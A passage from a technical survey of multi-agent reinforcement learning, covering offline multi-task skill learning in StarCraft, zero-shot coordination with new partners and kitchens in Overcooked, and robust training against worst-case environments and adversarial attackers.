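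The second stage uses a form of QMIX in which agents choose skills instead of actions. It penalises the values of choices that are poorly represented in the logs. Agents will not see the full state after training, so each also learns to predict from its own history which skill the encoder would have assigned. At test time, each agent picks the skill with the highest value, and the decoder turns it into an action.

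In *Learning Generalizable Skills from Offline Multi-Task Data for Multi-Agent Cooperation*, Liu, Shu and colleagues (2025) argue that ODIS does not capture how situations develop or what is particular to each task. Their method, HiSSD, computes a common skill and a task-specific skill from each agent's observation. It trains the common skills of all the agents to jointly predict the next global state, giving more weight to steps that turned out better than expected. It trains the task-specific skills to be similar for agents in the same task and different for agents in different tasks. A decoder learns to imitate the logged action from the observation and both skills. HiSSD needs no shared information after training.

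With expert logs, HiSSD won 61 per cent of battles on unseen StarCraft tasks. It won 46 per cent without the common skills, and 55 per cent with them but without predicting the next state. ODIS had a less clear advantage in the same tests, averaging about 48 per cent against 47 for the better of two plain imitation methods. With logs of medium quality, ODIS led by about 35 per cent to 26. Skills may therefore help most when the logs contain mistakes that an imitator would copy.

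### Between the training battles and beyond them

*STAIRS-Former* (Jeon, Cho and Sung, 2026) reran ODIS and HiSSD and compared them with a new method. All three methods take lists of objects as input, following UPDeT. The table gives win rates after training on expert logs from three battles: 3 marines against 3, 5 against 6, and 9 against 10.

| Unseen battle | Within the trained numbers? | ODIS | HiSSD | STAIRS-Former |
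|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 against 4 | Yes | 88% | 100% | 98% |
| 7 against 8 | Yes | 13% | 43% | 25% |
| 8 against 9 | Yes | 9% | 49% | 36% |
| 12 against 12 | No | 16% | 79% | 99% |
| 10 against 11 | No | 29% | 81% | 88% |
| 10 against 12 | No | 0% | 11% | 6% |
| 13 against 15 | No | 0% | 3% | 1% |

Being inside the training range did not guarantee a high win rate. HiSSD did far better at 12 against 12, which is outside the range, than at 7 against 8, which is inside it. The balance of forces seems to matter more. All the methods did badly when the enemy had two extra marines, an advantage that never occurred in training. These battles are also harder, and the table doesn't give the win rate of a team trained on each one, so it is unclear how much of the drop in win rate comes from unfamiliarity.

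The measured gap between methods also varies between studies. In battles of ten against ten, ODIS won 94 per cent and HiSSD 98 per cent in Liu and colleagues' tests, but ODIS won 43 per cent and HiSSD 99 per cent in Jeon and colleagues' tests. One possible reason is that Liu and colleagues report the best policy from each run, while Jeon and colleagues report the final one.

Jeon and colleagues found that HiSSD spread its attention almost evenly over all objects, even in a battle it had trained on. Their method, STAIRS-Former, uses more layers of attention and two memories, one updated at every step and the other at longer intervals. It also hides random objects during training, much as FlickerFusion does, but never the target of the logged action. Across three sets of StarCraft tasks and logs of four quality levels, it won 64 per cent of battles on unseen tasks, compared with 55 per cent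 for HiSSD and 32 per cent for ODIS. When it was trained without hiding objects, it still won 62 per cent, so the other changes account for most of its lead.

On SMACv2, STAIRS-Former won 31 per cent of battles on training tasks and 30 per cent on unseen ones. The drop is small, but it lost more than two-thirds of its battles in both cases.

### A robot with a broken joint

Liu and colleagues also ran one of the few multi-task experiments that change the dynamics. Six agents each control one joint of a simulated running robot. One task uses the complete robot, and each of the other six disables a different agent, so its joint no longer helps the robot run. They trained HiSSD on logs from the complete robot and four of the disabled versions, then tested it on the other two without further training.

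| Disabled joint, unseen in training | Imitation | Implicit Q-learning | ODIS | HiSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Back shin | 1,965 | 1,975 | 3,218 | 3,472 |
| Front foot | 3,468 | 3,948 | 3,931 | 4,175 |

With the back shin disabled, both skill-based methods scored far higher than imitation or implicit Q-learning, a standard offline method. With the front foot disabled, HiSSD still scored well above imitation, but its leads over implicit Q-learning and ODIS were smaller than the variation between runs. The result shows that training on several faults can prepare a team for another fault of the same kind. A designer who disables four joints in training has foreseen that joints may fail, even though the two new faults do not lie numerically between the old ones. The experiment does not test a change in friction or a fault that reverses a joint's movement.

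### One model for three games: MARL-GPT

In *MARL-GPT*, Nesterova, Cherepanov and colleagues (2026) trained a single transformer with seven million parameters on StarCraft battles, simulated football and grid pathfinding. The training data came from expert policies and contained 400 million samples from SMACv2 (StarCraft), 100 million from football and a billion from POGEMA (pathfinding).

The model represents each number in an observation as a separate input vector. It adds four learned labels to each vector: which property the number describes, which agent it belongs to, which team that agent is on, and how long ago the observation was made. For example, one input could be the second enemy's health one step ago. A person has to assign these labels for each game. The output layer is the same in all three games, and a mask blocks unavailable actions. Each agent acts only on its own recent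 observations.

The model often matched the specialised experts on its training tasks. For example, it won 93 per cent of five-a-side battles with the Terran army, while the expert won 91 per cent. But in the hardest full football match, it won 68 per cent of the time, compared with 94 per cent for the expert.

The experiments on team size show the effect of coverage. Nesterova and colleagues trained the model on battles in which five units fought five or six. They compared it with a model trained on the same kinds of battle plus one task with ten Terran units on each side. Terran, Protoss and Zerg are StarCraft's three armies.

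| Battle | Five-unit teams only | Five-unit teams only, no imitation loss | With the ten-unit Terran task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terran, 7 against 7 | 16% | 60% | 86% |
| Terran, 10 against 10 | 0% | 47% | 83% (trained) |
| Protoss, 10 against 10 | 0% | 8% | 61% |
| Zerg, 10 against 10 | 1% | 28% | 22% |

Adding one task with ten-unit teams brought the seven-a-side battle within the range of team sizes seen in training, and the win rate in that battle rose from 16 to 86 per cent. Training now included ten-unit teams and all three armies, but never ten Protoss or ten Zerg units, so the Protoss and Zerg battles became new combinations of a familiar army and a familiar team size. The model handled these combinations much better than an entirely new team size.

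Coverage is only a partial explanation. Dropping the part of the training loss that imitates the experts also improved results in the larger battles, without adding any new tasks, but it lowered the win rate in the familiar five-a-side Terran battle from 88 to 80 per cent.

Nesterova and colleagues watched the failures and saw that teams often did not attack the last remaining enemies. The model has a numbered output for each enemy, and the highest numbers never occurred in the smaller battles. UPDeT avoids this problem by computing the value of an attack from the target's own features. Training on more tasks can hide this design fault by making every number appear in training, but the fault would reappear in a still larger battle.

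New kinds of unit were also a problem. A model trained without any Terran battles won 44 per cent of the five-a-side Terran ones, half as many as the model trained on them. It failed mainly in battles with healing units, which had no counterpart in its training data.

Pathfinding gave the best results outside the training distribution. The model was trained on random maps and mazes, then tested on maps of warehouses and cities. The table shows how often its agents reached their goals, compared with a central planner that has access to the whole map.

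| Map type | In training? | MARL-GPT, share of planner's rate | Imitation only, share of planner's rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Yes | 54% | 68% |
| Mazes | Yes | 62% | 65% |
| Warehouse | No | 43% | 63% |
| Cities | No | 78% | 78% |

With imitation only, the model did about as well on unseen maps as on familiar ones. Imitation had hurt extrapolation in StarCraft but helped on the warehouse maps, perhaps because the planner is a much stronger teacher than the StarCraft experts. The five moves and their effects also stay the same on a new kind of map, so what an agent learned about getting past a wall in a maze is still useful in a warehouse.

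None of these results shows that learning one game helps with another. Nesterova and colleagues did not compare the joint model with an identical one trained on a single game, and the rival methods in their main comparison lacked the four labels. They also point out that the same output can mean entirely different actions in different games, and that transfer to a new game is not yet possible.

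## New environments combined with new partners

In most of the multi-task experiments, agents worked with the teammates they had trained with. A warehouse that buys robots from a second supplier gives its original robots new partners, even if the floor plan stays the same. As Jing and colleagues showed with their formula, a new partner changes the dynamics each original robot faces. If the robots also move to a new building, their partners and their environment change at the same time.

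### Conventions in a game with two goals

*Cross-environment Cooperation Enables Zero-shot Multi-agent Coordination* (Jha, Carvalho et al., 2025) illustrates the problem with two agents, red and blue, starting on opposite sides of a small open grid. Two green cells are equally far from both agents. The team gains 3 points for every step on which the agents occupy different green cells, and loses 1 point on every step.

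| | Blue takes the upper cell | Blue takes the lower cell |
|---|---|---|
| Red takes the upper cell | −1 per step | 2 per step |
| Red takes the lower cell | 2 per step | −1 per step |

The two successful plans are equally good, so a team has to pick one arbitrarily, a choice researchers call a convention. In self-play, an agent trains only with copies of itself or with the same teammates throughout. Once the team has found one plan, neither agent gains by switching alone, so the team has little reason to explore the other plan.

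Cross-play pairs agents from separate training runs. If S(πᵢ, πⱼ) is the return when an agent from run i works with one from run j, the self-play score is the average of S(πᵢ, πᵢ), and the cross-play score is the average over all pairs with i ≠ j. In the two-goal game, if half the runs converge to each plan, about half the mixed pairs head for the same cell. A small gap between the two scores is not conclusive, because agents from all the runs may have learned the same convention by chance. Jha and colleagues therefore also paired agents trained with different algorithms.

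The usual remedy is to train with varied partners. Fictitious Co-Play (FCP) first trains a population of self-play agents and saves copies of them at several stages of training, then trains a new agent to work with all of them. Efficient End-to-End Training (E3T) trains an agent without a population by pairing it with a copy of itself that sometimes acts at random, and adds a network that predicts the partner's actions.

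In the two-goal game, an FCP agent can learn to take whichever cell its partner leaves free. But it learns this for only one arrangement of the grid, and it failed when Jha and colleagues moved the green cells and the starting positions.

### CEC: many kitchens and one partner

Jha and colleagues propose Cross-Environment Cooperation (CEC), which varies the environment instead of the partner. The agent trains in self-play to maximise the average of S(π, π, m) over randomly generated tasks m. In the two-goal game, every episode has new starting positions and green cells.

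Jha and colleagues excluded the original arrangement from CEC's training, then tested CEC on that arrangement with new partners. CEC scored 0.931, on a scale where 1 means earning 2 points on each of the 100 steps. An ideal agent would need three steps to reach its cell, so it would score (97 × 2 − 3) / 200 = 0.955. Without memory in its network, CEC never earned a positive reward.

The larger experiment used Overcooked. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (2019) introduced the research version of the game, in which each soup takes three onions and earns 20 points. Most later work uses the same five hand-made kitchens. Jha and colleagues built a generator that takes the walls of one of these kitchens, places the onions, plates, pots and serving points at random, chooses new starting positions, and sometimes rotates the kitchen by 90 degrees. It can produce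 up to 1.16 × 10¹⁷ kitchens. CEC trained for 3 billion steps, so even with a new kitchen at every step it would have trained on at most one in 39 million of them.

FCP and E3T scored zero on 100 generated kitchens held out of training, while CEC agents could still deliver soups with new partners. Jha and colleagues suggest that agents trained in one kitchen learn fixed sequences, such as moving to the third cell from the left and interacting, rather than how to cook onions and deliver them.

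The result shows that training with varied partners does not substitute for training in varied kitchens, but the comparison favoured CEC. FCP and E3T had each trained in a single kitchen, so the 100 kitchens were out of distribution for them, whereas for CEC they were new samples from the generator it had trained on. The five standard kitchens give a fairer comparison, since FCP and E3T trained in them and CEC did not. CEC still had the higher average cross-play score there, although its generator had used those kitchens' walls.

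Jha and colleagues also trained copies of a CEC agent for another 100 million steps, each in one standard kitchen. This fine-tuning improved cross-play in those kitchens but lowered scores in the 100 generated kitchens, where the agents averaged 41.7 points, or about two soups per episode.

When CEC was combined with E3T's partly random partners, it scored 58.1 in the generated kitchens, better than the fine-tuned agents, but 28.2 in the standard ones, where CEC alone scored 130.5. Jha and colleagues think that varying both partners and kitchens made the training signal too noisy, and that the combination needs larger networks and longer training.

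### CEC with human partners

Eighty people then played with the agents, 40 in each of two standard kitchens. One was Coordination Ring, where the cooks move around a central block. The other was Counter Circuit, a larger ring where they can also pass items across the middle. CEC did better than FCP and ordinary self-play, although those methods had trained in the test kitchens and CEC had not. E3T, which had also trained in them, scored higher than CEC.

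The participants nevertheless preferred CEC and its fine-tuned version to E3T. They rated CEC the most adaptable and the least frustrating, and it collided with them least often. Jha and colleagues suggest that an agent that gives way and adapts can score lower when its human partner plays badly. An agent can also score highly by doing most of the work alone, so the ratings measure something that the score does not.

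The study also shows that cross-play does not always predict results with people. CEC beat E3T in cross-play averaged over the five kitchens, but scored lower than E3T with people in the two hardest. *Cognitively Constrained Partners for Zero-Shot Coordination in Real-Time Partitioned Control* (2026) proposes a study to test whether cross-play rankings hold with human players.

### CECP: varied kitchens and varied partners

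Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, returned to the combination that had given CEC trouble. Their method, Cross-Environment Co-Play (CECP), trains in two stages:

1. Train several agents separately, each in self-play across generated environments, as in CEC. Save each one at an early, a middle and a late stage of training.
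2. Freeze these agents. Train a new agent, the cooperator, with partners drawn from them and environments drawn from the generator.

The cooperator π_c maximises the average of S(π_c, π_p, m) over both partners π_p and tasks m. A recurrent network condenses the cooperator's history into a vector z, and a second network predicts the next state s′ from z and the cooperator's own action a. Training also penalises −log p(s′ | z, a), which is large when the second network gave the true next state a low probability. If the partner is about to drop an onion into a pot, a correct prediction must include the extra onion, so z must contain information about the partner as well as the kitchen.

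Zhang and colleagues first tested the method in a foraging game, where two agents earn a reward only if they reach the same one of two goals and stay there. When both the partner and the goal positions were familiar, all methods did well. With new goal positions, self-play and FCP failed. CEC handled new positions with a familiar partner, but when the partner was also new, it scored only about half as much as CECP.

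In Overcooked, CECP had the highest average cross-play score in the five standard kitchens, which it had not trained in, and also beat CEC in 100 held-out generated kitchens. Seventy-three people then each played one game with each of six methods, in either Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit. CECP scored significantly higher than the other five, and participants found it more adaptable and less frustrating.

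The cooperator also seems to learn about its partner during a game. A simple classifier could tell from z whether a partner came from an early, middle or late stage of training, and its accuracy rose as the episode went on. In the same test on CEC's internal vector, accuracy did not rise. In one situation in Coordination Ring, the cooperator put its onion in the nearest pot when its partner was skilled, leaving the last one for its partner to add. With a less trained partner, it tended to finish filling another pot itself, so that at least one soup would start cooking.

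These experiments leave some doubt about how much of the gain comes from varied partners. CECP's six training partners and its cooperator each trained for 3 billion steps, or 21 billion in all, compared with 3 billion for a CEC agent. CECP is also trained to predict the next state, and removing this task clearly lowered cross-play scores. Isolating the effect of the partners would require a comparison with CEC trained on the same prediction task. The human study also did not include E3T, the method that had outscored CEC when paired with people.

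*Automatic Curriculum Design for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (You, Ha and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent trained on 6,000 generated kitchens with earlier copies of itself as partners. The paper predates the claim by Zhang and colleagues that no one had successfully combined varied environments with varied partners. Its training method favours the pairs of kitchen and partner that give the lowest return. The method beat three other ways of choosing training kitchens when tested in five unseen kitchens with a program that imitates human play, and the paper reports good results with people too. However, all the partners came from one agent's training history, so they probably differed more in skill than in convention.

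### Does varied terrain prevent private conventions?

Jha and colleagues see CEC as a way to learn general habits of cooperation, such as keeping out of a partner's way. Results from the foraging game suggest that agents trained across many environments can still form conventions that outsiders do not share.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) helps to explain the disagreement by separating two reasons why a pair may fail. The agents may have incompatible conventions, or one of them may face situations it never met in training. In the paper's example of the second problem, Alice sees a cat or a dog and presses one of several buttons. Each button lights an odd-numbered or an even-numbered bulb depending on the animal, and Bob has to name the animal. Odd and even mean the same thing whichever button Alice presses, so they need no convention. A Bob trained in self-play still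 fails with a new Alice, because he has seen only the bulbs that his own Alice used. A Bob trained with an Alice who presses buttons at random scores perfectly with every partner.

To find out which problem dominates in Overcooked, Gessler and colleagues collected states from games between separately trained agents and started further training from those states. Each agent still trained only in self-play.

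| Kitchen | Ordinary self-play: own partner | New partner | Varied starting states: own partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 259 | 257 | 259 | 255 |
| Coordination Ring | 214 | 96 | 269 | 198 |
| Forced Coordination | 199 | 138 | 200 | 193 |
| Counter Circuit | 163 | 59 | 184 | 140 |

Varied starting states nearly closed the gap in Forced Coordination and greatly reduced it in the two ring-shaped kitchens, without varied partners. Generated kitchens also put agents in many unfamiliar situations, which may explain much of CEC's success with new partners. But the agents in the ring-shaped kitchens still lost about a quarter of their score with a new partner, so unfamiliar states may not be the only cause of the gap.

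Varying the starting states works much less well when one agent has information that the other lacks. In one OvercookedV2 kitchen, only one cook can see the recipe. That cook can give up points to press a button that shows it to the other, or use a private signal, such as placing an ingredient on a particular counter. Self-play agents scored 154 with their own partners and −55 with new ones, since wrong dishes lose points. Varied starting states raised the score with new partners only to −17, while FCP, which trains agents with varied partners, reached 46. In four of six such kitchens, cooks had to establish a signal or use the button. FCP had the best scores with new partners in those four, though its scores were still low.

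Training on varied layouts can break a convention that depends on a particular place, such as always walking clockwise around one counter, but it gives agents no reason to drop a rule that works everywhere. In the foraging game, "meet at the goal further to the left" succeeds wherever the goals are, as long as both agents follow it. Another team might always meet at the goal further to the right. Moving the goals during training would not reveal that the two rules conflict, because agents train only with their own teammates.

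CEC's own results are consistent with this. Jha and colleagues added a second pair of goal cells to their two-goal game, which raised the number of successful plans from two to four. CEC's score with new partners in the original arrangement then fell from 0.931 to 0.404, so varied positions no longer brought it close to a perfect score. FCP scored even lower, at 0.251, and some of CEC's fall may have come from a harder learning problem.

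Zhang and colleagues also looked for conventions among the CEC agents that served as CECP's partners, and found that at one point in Coordination Ring some preferred to set off clockwise and others anticlockwise. This difference need not cause failure, because an agent may still be able to follow a partner going the other way. Jha and colleagues describe a CEC agent in Counter Circuit that worked with self-play partners going in either direction. CEC therefore seems to weaken conventions in Overcooked without removing them, and to leave them largely in place in the foraging game.

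### State blocking: new partners without new kitchens

Kang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking*, use changes to the task to produce different conventions on purpose. During training, they select a state and penalise the partner for coming near it:

penalised reward = R − α / (distance to the blocked state + ε),

where α sets the size of the penalty and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If the blocked state lies on the clockwise route, the partner learns to go the other way. The main agent trains half the time with copies of itself and half with such partners, but receives the normal reward and does not know which state is blocked.

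Blocking a state that the task requires, such as picking up a plate, would produce a useless partner. The method therefore estimates ΔV, the value lost by blocking each state, and chooses states to block with probability proportional to exp(−βΔV). With β = 1, a state with ΔV = 2 is chosen about 0.14 times as often as one with ΔV = 0. Early in training, β is close to 0, so all states are about equally likely to be chosen.

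The clearest result comes from a game in which four agents must cover four goals. There are 24 ways to assign the agents to the goals, and if three agents follow one assignment and a newcomer follows another, the newcomer's goal may already be taken. Ordinary self-play scored 990 with familiar partners and 77 with new ones. With new partners, FCP scored 236 and state blocking scored 957.

Kang and colleagues also compared the methods in Overcooked, where they retrained CEC with its official code.

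| Kitchen | Self-play: own partner | New partner | CEC: own partner | New partner | State blocking: own partner | New partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counter Circuit | 158 | 32 | 82 | 52 | 246 | 168 |
| Coordination Ring | 287 | 41 | 203 | 175 | 333 | 316 |
| Cramped Room | 253 | 187 | 221 | 219 | 257 | 256 |
| Forced Coordination | 200 | 10 | 112 | 81 | 193 | 160 |

CEC lost far less than self-play when its partner changed, but still lost 37 per cent in Counter Circuit and 28 per cent in Forced Coordination. This is further evidence that training in varied kitchens does not fully prevent private conventions. State blocking had the highest scores with new partners in all four kitchens and in a study with 40 people. However, it was trained and tuned separately for each test kitchen, so these results do not measure how well it works in new kitchens.

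More variety among partners is not always better, despite state blocking's success. In *On the Interplay of Training Population Diversity, Theory of Mind, and Zero-Shot Coordination*, Hedayatian, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) produced the most varied population of the methods they compared in Overcooked, but the agents trained with it coordinated worse with new partners. Zhang and colleagues measured how much partners' action probabilities differed in the same states. CECP's partners scored 0.30 and those of CoMeDi, a rival method, scored 0.43, yet CECP did better in cross-play.

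*PopGen* (2026) found that variety helped, but the gain in average reward levelled off beyond a population of four. It also reported each agent's score with its worst partner. In Overcooked, this score fell to zero for self-play and FCP. An average over many partners can hide such a failure, but it would matter in a warehouse with one incompatible robot.

### Teams with only a few unfamiliar members

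In *IPPO Learns the Game, Not the Team*, LeRoy and Kolb (2025) question whether varied partners are necessary. In their game, two observers spot moving targets for two drones to catch. One group of agents learned independently with the same teammates throughout. Another trained with teammates that rotated among three learning algorithms. LeRoy and Kolb then replaced one agent in each episode with an agent trained by a fourth algorithm, DDQN.

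The independent learners averaged 129 points with the newcomer and 125 without it, so they showed no measurable loss. The agents with rotating partners averaged 175 with the newcomer, but the difference between the groups was not significant (the standard deviations were 154 and 180). With scores this variable, a large advantage could go undetected, so the result is only weak evidence that the two methods are equally good.

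LeRoy and Kolb suggest that independent learners avoid private conventions because their teammates' behaviour keeps changing during training. But the self-play agents in Kang and colleagues' experiments also learned independently and still failed with new partners. LeRoy and Kolb's game may be a better explanation, because its targets move unpredictably and its starting positions vary, so agents meet many situations even with the same teammates.

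Three of the four team members were also familiar, which makes the test easier. In *Towards Zero-Shot Coordination between Teams of Agents*, Abderezaei, Lin and colleagues (2025) varied the share of familiar members in versions of Overcooked for two, three and five players. Their method trains several copies of one policy alongside partners from a population. In five-player teams, it outperformed ordinary self-play only when at least three members were unfamiliar. With fewer unfamiliar members, the self-play agents could do most of the work among themselves, and in a kitchen that needed little coordination they did better however many members were unfamiliar. Training with varied partners may therefore matter less when a warehouse adds one new robot to a large fleet than when it merges two fleets.

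### Every kitchen follows the same rules

In the formal models of both CEC and CECP, a task determines only the starting state. The transition and reward functions are the same in every task. Walls and pots are part of the starting state, so a new task can have a new layout but not a slippery floor or a new recipe. Zhang and colleagues describe their partners as coming from "varied dynamics", though their definition keeps the dynamics fixed. Both methods use only two-player teams and, in Overcooked, kitchens that fit on a 9 × 9 grid.

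Changing the dynamics along with the partner would add a difficulty that neither study tests. Suppose a robot sees its new partner repeatedly stop one cell beyond a shelf. The floor may be slippery, or the partner may have a habit of stopping there. The robot's best response depends on the cause, because only a slippery floor would affect its own movements. Predicting the next state may not be enough to tell the two apart, since the partner's next position is the same in both cases. The robot might have to test the floor itself, but an agent trained only where the dynamics never change has had no reason to learn to do that.

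## Training against worst-case conditions

Training on many tasks usually aims for a high average return, and a good average can hide a disaster in a rare environment. Robust training instead judges a joint policy by its return in the worst environment from a stated collection, called the uncertainty set. If U is the set and J(π, P) is the expected return of joint policy π in environment P, robust training looks for the policy that achieves

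max over π of [ min over P in U of J(π, P) ].

In the wet-floor example, suppose now that the floor is wet on only one day in ten and the robots cannot tell which.

| Policy | Dry floor | Wet floor | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always drive fast | 10 | −20 | 7 | −20 |
| Always drive slowly | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Driving fast scores higher than driving slowly on average but lower in the worst case. The robust objective does not depend on how likely each environment is, so driving slowly would still score higher on it if the floor were wet on only one day in a thousand.

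### Robust Markov games

A Markov game models several agents that may each have their own reward. A robust Markov game adds an uncertainty set, which contains possible environments around a nominal model, the designer's best estimate of the environment. Each agent judges a joint policy by the lowest return the agent could get across the set.

*Roping in Uncertainty* (2024) uses a set of possible transition and reward functions. In *Multi-Environment POMDPs*, Bovy, Suilen and colleagues (2025) look for one policy that a single agent can use under any model in a finite list, for instance when experts disagree about which model is right. The models can differ in their observations as well as their transitions and rewards. Other work assumes an adversary who controls some agents' actions or tampers with their observations. In one attack in *Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework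 for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, the adversary picks an agent at each step and shifts its observation in the direction that lowers that agent's action value.

For unrestricted sets, computing the best robust policy is NP-hard, as *Best-Effort Policies for Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out, so no known method solves every case efficiently. Most work therefore assumes a rectangular set, in which the adversary chooses the worst transitions separately for each state and joint action. Robust values then follow the usual step-by-step recursion with an added minimum:

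Q(s, **a**) = r(s, **a**) + γ min over P in U(s, **a**) of E[max Q(s′, **a**′)].

The drawback is that the adversary may be harsher than any real warehouse. It can make the floor slippery only in the cells where a skid does the most damage, whereas the location of a real spill doesn't depend on the robots' planned routes.

The size of the set of conditions used in training determines how much ordinary performance the team gives up. Suppose driving slowly always earns a robot 6 points, while driving fast earns −20 if it skids and 10 otherwise. If it skids with probability p, driving fast earns 10 − 30p on average. If the set allows p to reach 0.1, driving fast averages at least 7, so the robots drive fast. If the set allows p to reach 0.2, the worst-case average falls to 4, so the robots drive slowly and earn 6 instead of 10 on dry days, when they would not skid.

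*Best-Effort Policies* lessens this drawback when several policies tie for the best worst-case performance, by choosing one that no other policy dominates in milder conditions. Its method is for single agents, and it would not help here because driving slowly is the only policy with the best worst-case performance.

### One worst case for the whole team

Agents that each prepare for their own worst case may fail to coordinate. Suppose two robots must meet in either the north or the south aisle to lift a shelf. If robot 1 prepares for a wet north aisle and robot 2 for a wet south aisle, robot 1 goes south and robot 2 goes north, so they cannot lift the shelf.

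In *Distributionally Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Robust Value Factorization*, Qu, Yeh and colleagues (2026) give a counterexample of this kind. To fix the problem, they find the one model that is worst for the team at its best robust joint action, and calculate every agent's values in that model. They prove that if each agent then chooses its own best action, as in QMIX, the team still takes its best robust joint action. The proof requires that the agents' observations together reveal the full state, and that a method such as QMIX can represent the team's values in every model in the set.

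In one version, anything at all may happen next with probability ρ, which researchers call contamination. The training target becomes

r + γ(1 − ρ) E[max Q(s′, **a**′)].

This is the ordinary target with a lower discount, which falls from γ = 0.99 to 0.891 when ρ = 0.1. The team gives less weight to later rewards but learns nothing specific about wet floors. A second version instead limits the total variation distance from the nominal transitions. Qu and colleagues report that their methods beat ordinary value factorisation and an earlier robust method in unfamiliar versions of a building-climate simulator and StarCraft.

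If the set of environments considered in training includes the test environment, the robust value of a joint action is provably never higher than its true value in the test environment. This guarantee applies to exact values, which a trained network only estimates, and it does not apply if the test environment is outside the set.

### What a guarantee costs in samples

Theorists have also calculated how many simulated transitions are enough to learn a robust policy. The usual uncertainty set lets each transition distribution differ from the simulator's by a total variation distance of up to ρ. For this set, *Sample-Efficient Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in the Face of Environmental Uncertainty* (2024) proved a bound on the number of transitions that grows with the number of joint actions.

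Two other papers avoided this growth by changing the uncertainty set. *Minimax-Optimal Multi-Agent Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used a contamination set, and *Breaking the Curse of Multiagency in Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) centred the set on transitions averaged over the other agents' policies. Wang (2026), in *Breaking the Joint Action Space Dependence in Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, also avoided it but kept the usual set.

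In the table, S is the number of states, H is the number of steps in an episode, Aᵢ is the number of actions of agent i, and ε is the permitted error. D is the smaller of H and 1/ρ.

| Uncertainty set | Samples, ignoring constants and logarithms | Action factor for ten robots with five actions each |
|---|---|---|
| Total variation, 2024 bound | S H³ D (A₁ × … × Aₙ) / ε² | 9,765,625 |
| Contamination | S H³ D (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / ε² | 50 |
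| Centred on others' policies | S H⁶ D (A₁ + … + Aₙ) / ε⁴ | 50 |
| Total variation, Wang's bound | S H⁵ D⁴ (largest Aᵢ) / ε⁴ | 5 |

The difficulty is that taking the worst case before averaging can give a different value from taking it afterwards. Suppose the next state is worth either 0 or 1, and the adversary can move up to 0.5 of the probability from one state to the other. The worst-case value is 0.5 if robot 2's action leads to the good state and 0 if it leads to the bad state. If robot 2 picks each action with equal probability, the correct value is the average of these, 0.25. Averaging the transitions first gives 0, because the good state then has a probability of only 0.5 and the adversary can move all of it to the bad state.

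Wang's algorithm avoids this mistake by sampling a batch of next states for the joint action the agents actually chose. All the agents learn from the same batch, so the number of samples per round does not grow with the number of agents.

The new bound has higher powers of H, D and 1/ε, so it is smaller than the 2024 one only for large teams. With episodes of 100 steps, ρ = 0.1 and ε = 0.1, the older bound is smaller for up to 13 robots with five actions each. With only 1,000 states, Wang's formula then gives about 5 × 10²¹ samples. An algorithm may need far fewer samples than its upper bound, but the theorem gives no practical assurance at this scale.

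All four results assume a simulator that can start from any state and joint action. *Sample-Efficient Distributionally Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Online Interaction* (2025) drops this assumption, but according to Wang, its bounds again grow with the number of joint actions. *Distributionally Robust Online Markov Game with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) criticises an earlier online method for allowing only very small uncertainty sets. If the rarest possible transition has probability 0.1 and an episode has 100 steps, that method's limit on the set's radius can be as low as 0.001. *Taming the Curses of Multiagency in Robust Markov Games* (2026) addresses large state spaces by assuming the game has a linear structure.

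Wang's algorithm also doesn't guarantee that a cooperative team will find its best joint policy. It finds an equilibrium, in which no agent can improve its own worst-case return much by ignoring its recommended actions. If two robots earn 10 by meeting in the north aisle and 6 by meeting in the south aisle, always meeting in the south is an equilibrium, because neither robot gains by going north alone.

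### ERNIE: policies that change smoothly

Practical methods approximate the worst case during ordinary training. Bukharin, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization*, introduced ERNIE, which discourages a policy from changing its behaviour sharply when an observation changes slightly. For each observation o, it adds the penalty

R(o) = max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of D(π(o + δ), π(o)),

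where D measures the difference between the policy's two outputs. The algorithm starts with a small disturbance δ, adjusts it over several steps to increase that difference, then updates the policy to reduce it. To make training more stable, the policy's update also takes into account how the disturbance will respond.

Bukharin and colleagues prove that disturbances of size ε to the observations change the return by at most 2Lε / (1 − γ)², where L limits how quickly the action probabilities change with the observations. With L = 1, ε = 0.01 and rewards between −1 and 1, this bound is 2 when γ = 0.9, out of a possible range of 20. When γ = 0.99, it is 200, which is the entire range. They leave a similar analysis of changed transitions to future work.

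The ERNIE experiments do test changed transitions. Four agents learned to control the traffic lights on a two-by-two grid of junctions, then were tested with different car speeds, traffic flows, road networks and levels of sensor noise. ERNIE's reward was more stable than the ordinary method's under each change. Training with random Gaussian noise helped against similar noise but did poorly when car speeds changed. Over ten training runs, the best policies from all the methods performed equally well, and ERNIE had an advantage because it produced fewer bad ones.

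A policy should not be smooth where the best action changes abruptly. For example, a robot at the mouth of a one-way aisle should enter if it is on one side of a boundary, but turn round if it is a few centimetres away on the other side. Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge that real environments are not always smooth, and suggest varying the strength of the smoothness penalty with the state.

*Wolfpack Adversarial Attack for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) later compared ERNIE with other methods in StarCraft and reported that its average win rate was 97.5 per cent in one test condition and 76.6 per cent in another. A policy trained against the paper's own attack did better, so the choice of attack affects how robust a method appears.

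### ROMANCE: evolving the attackers

A robot that suddenly does the wrong thing can disrupt its teammates even if their sensors work perfectly. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues trained StarCraft teams to handle such failures with a method called ROMANCE (*Robust Multi-Agent Coordination via Evolutionary Generation of Auxiliary Adversarial Attackers*, 2023). An attacker chooses when to strike and which agent to target, then forces that agent to take the action it estimates to have the lowest value. The attacker can do this at most K times per episode, because unlimited attacks would make every battle unwinnable.

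Training against a single attacker could prepare the team for only one pattern of attack. ROMANCE therefore keeps an archive of attackers and repeats these steps:

1. Select several attackers from the archive, favouring those that do the most damage.
2. Train them to lower the team's reward, to save their attacks for important moments, and to differ from one another in their choice of victims.
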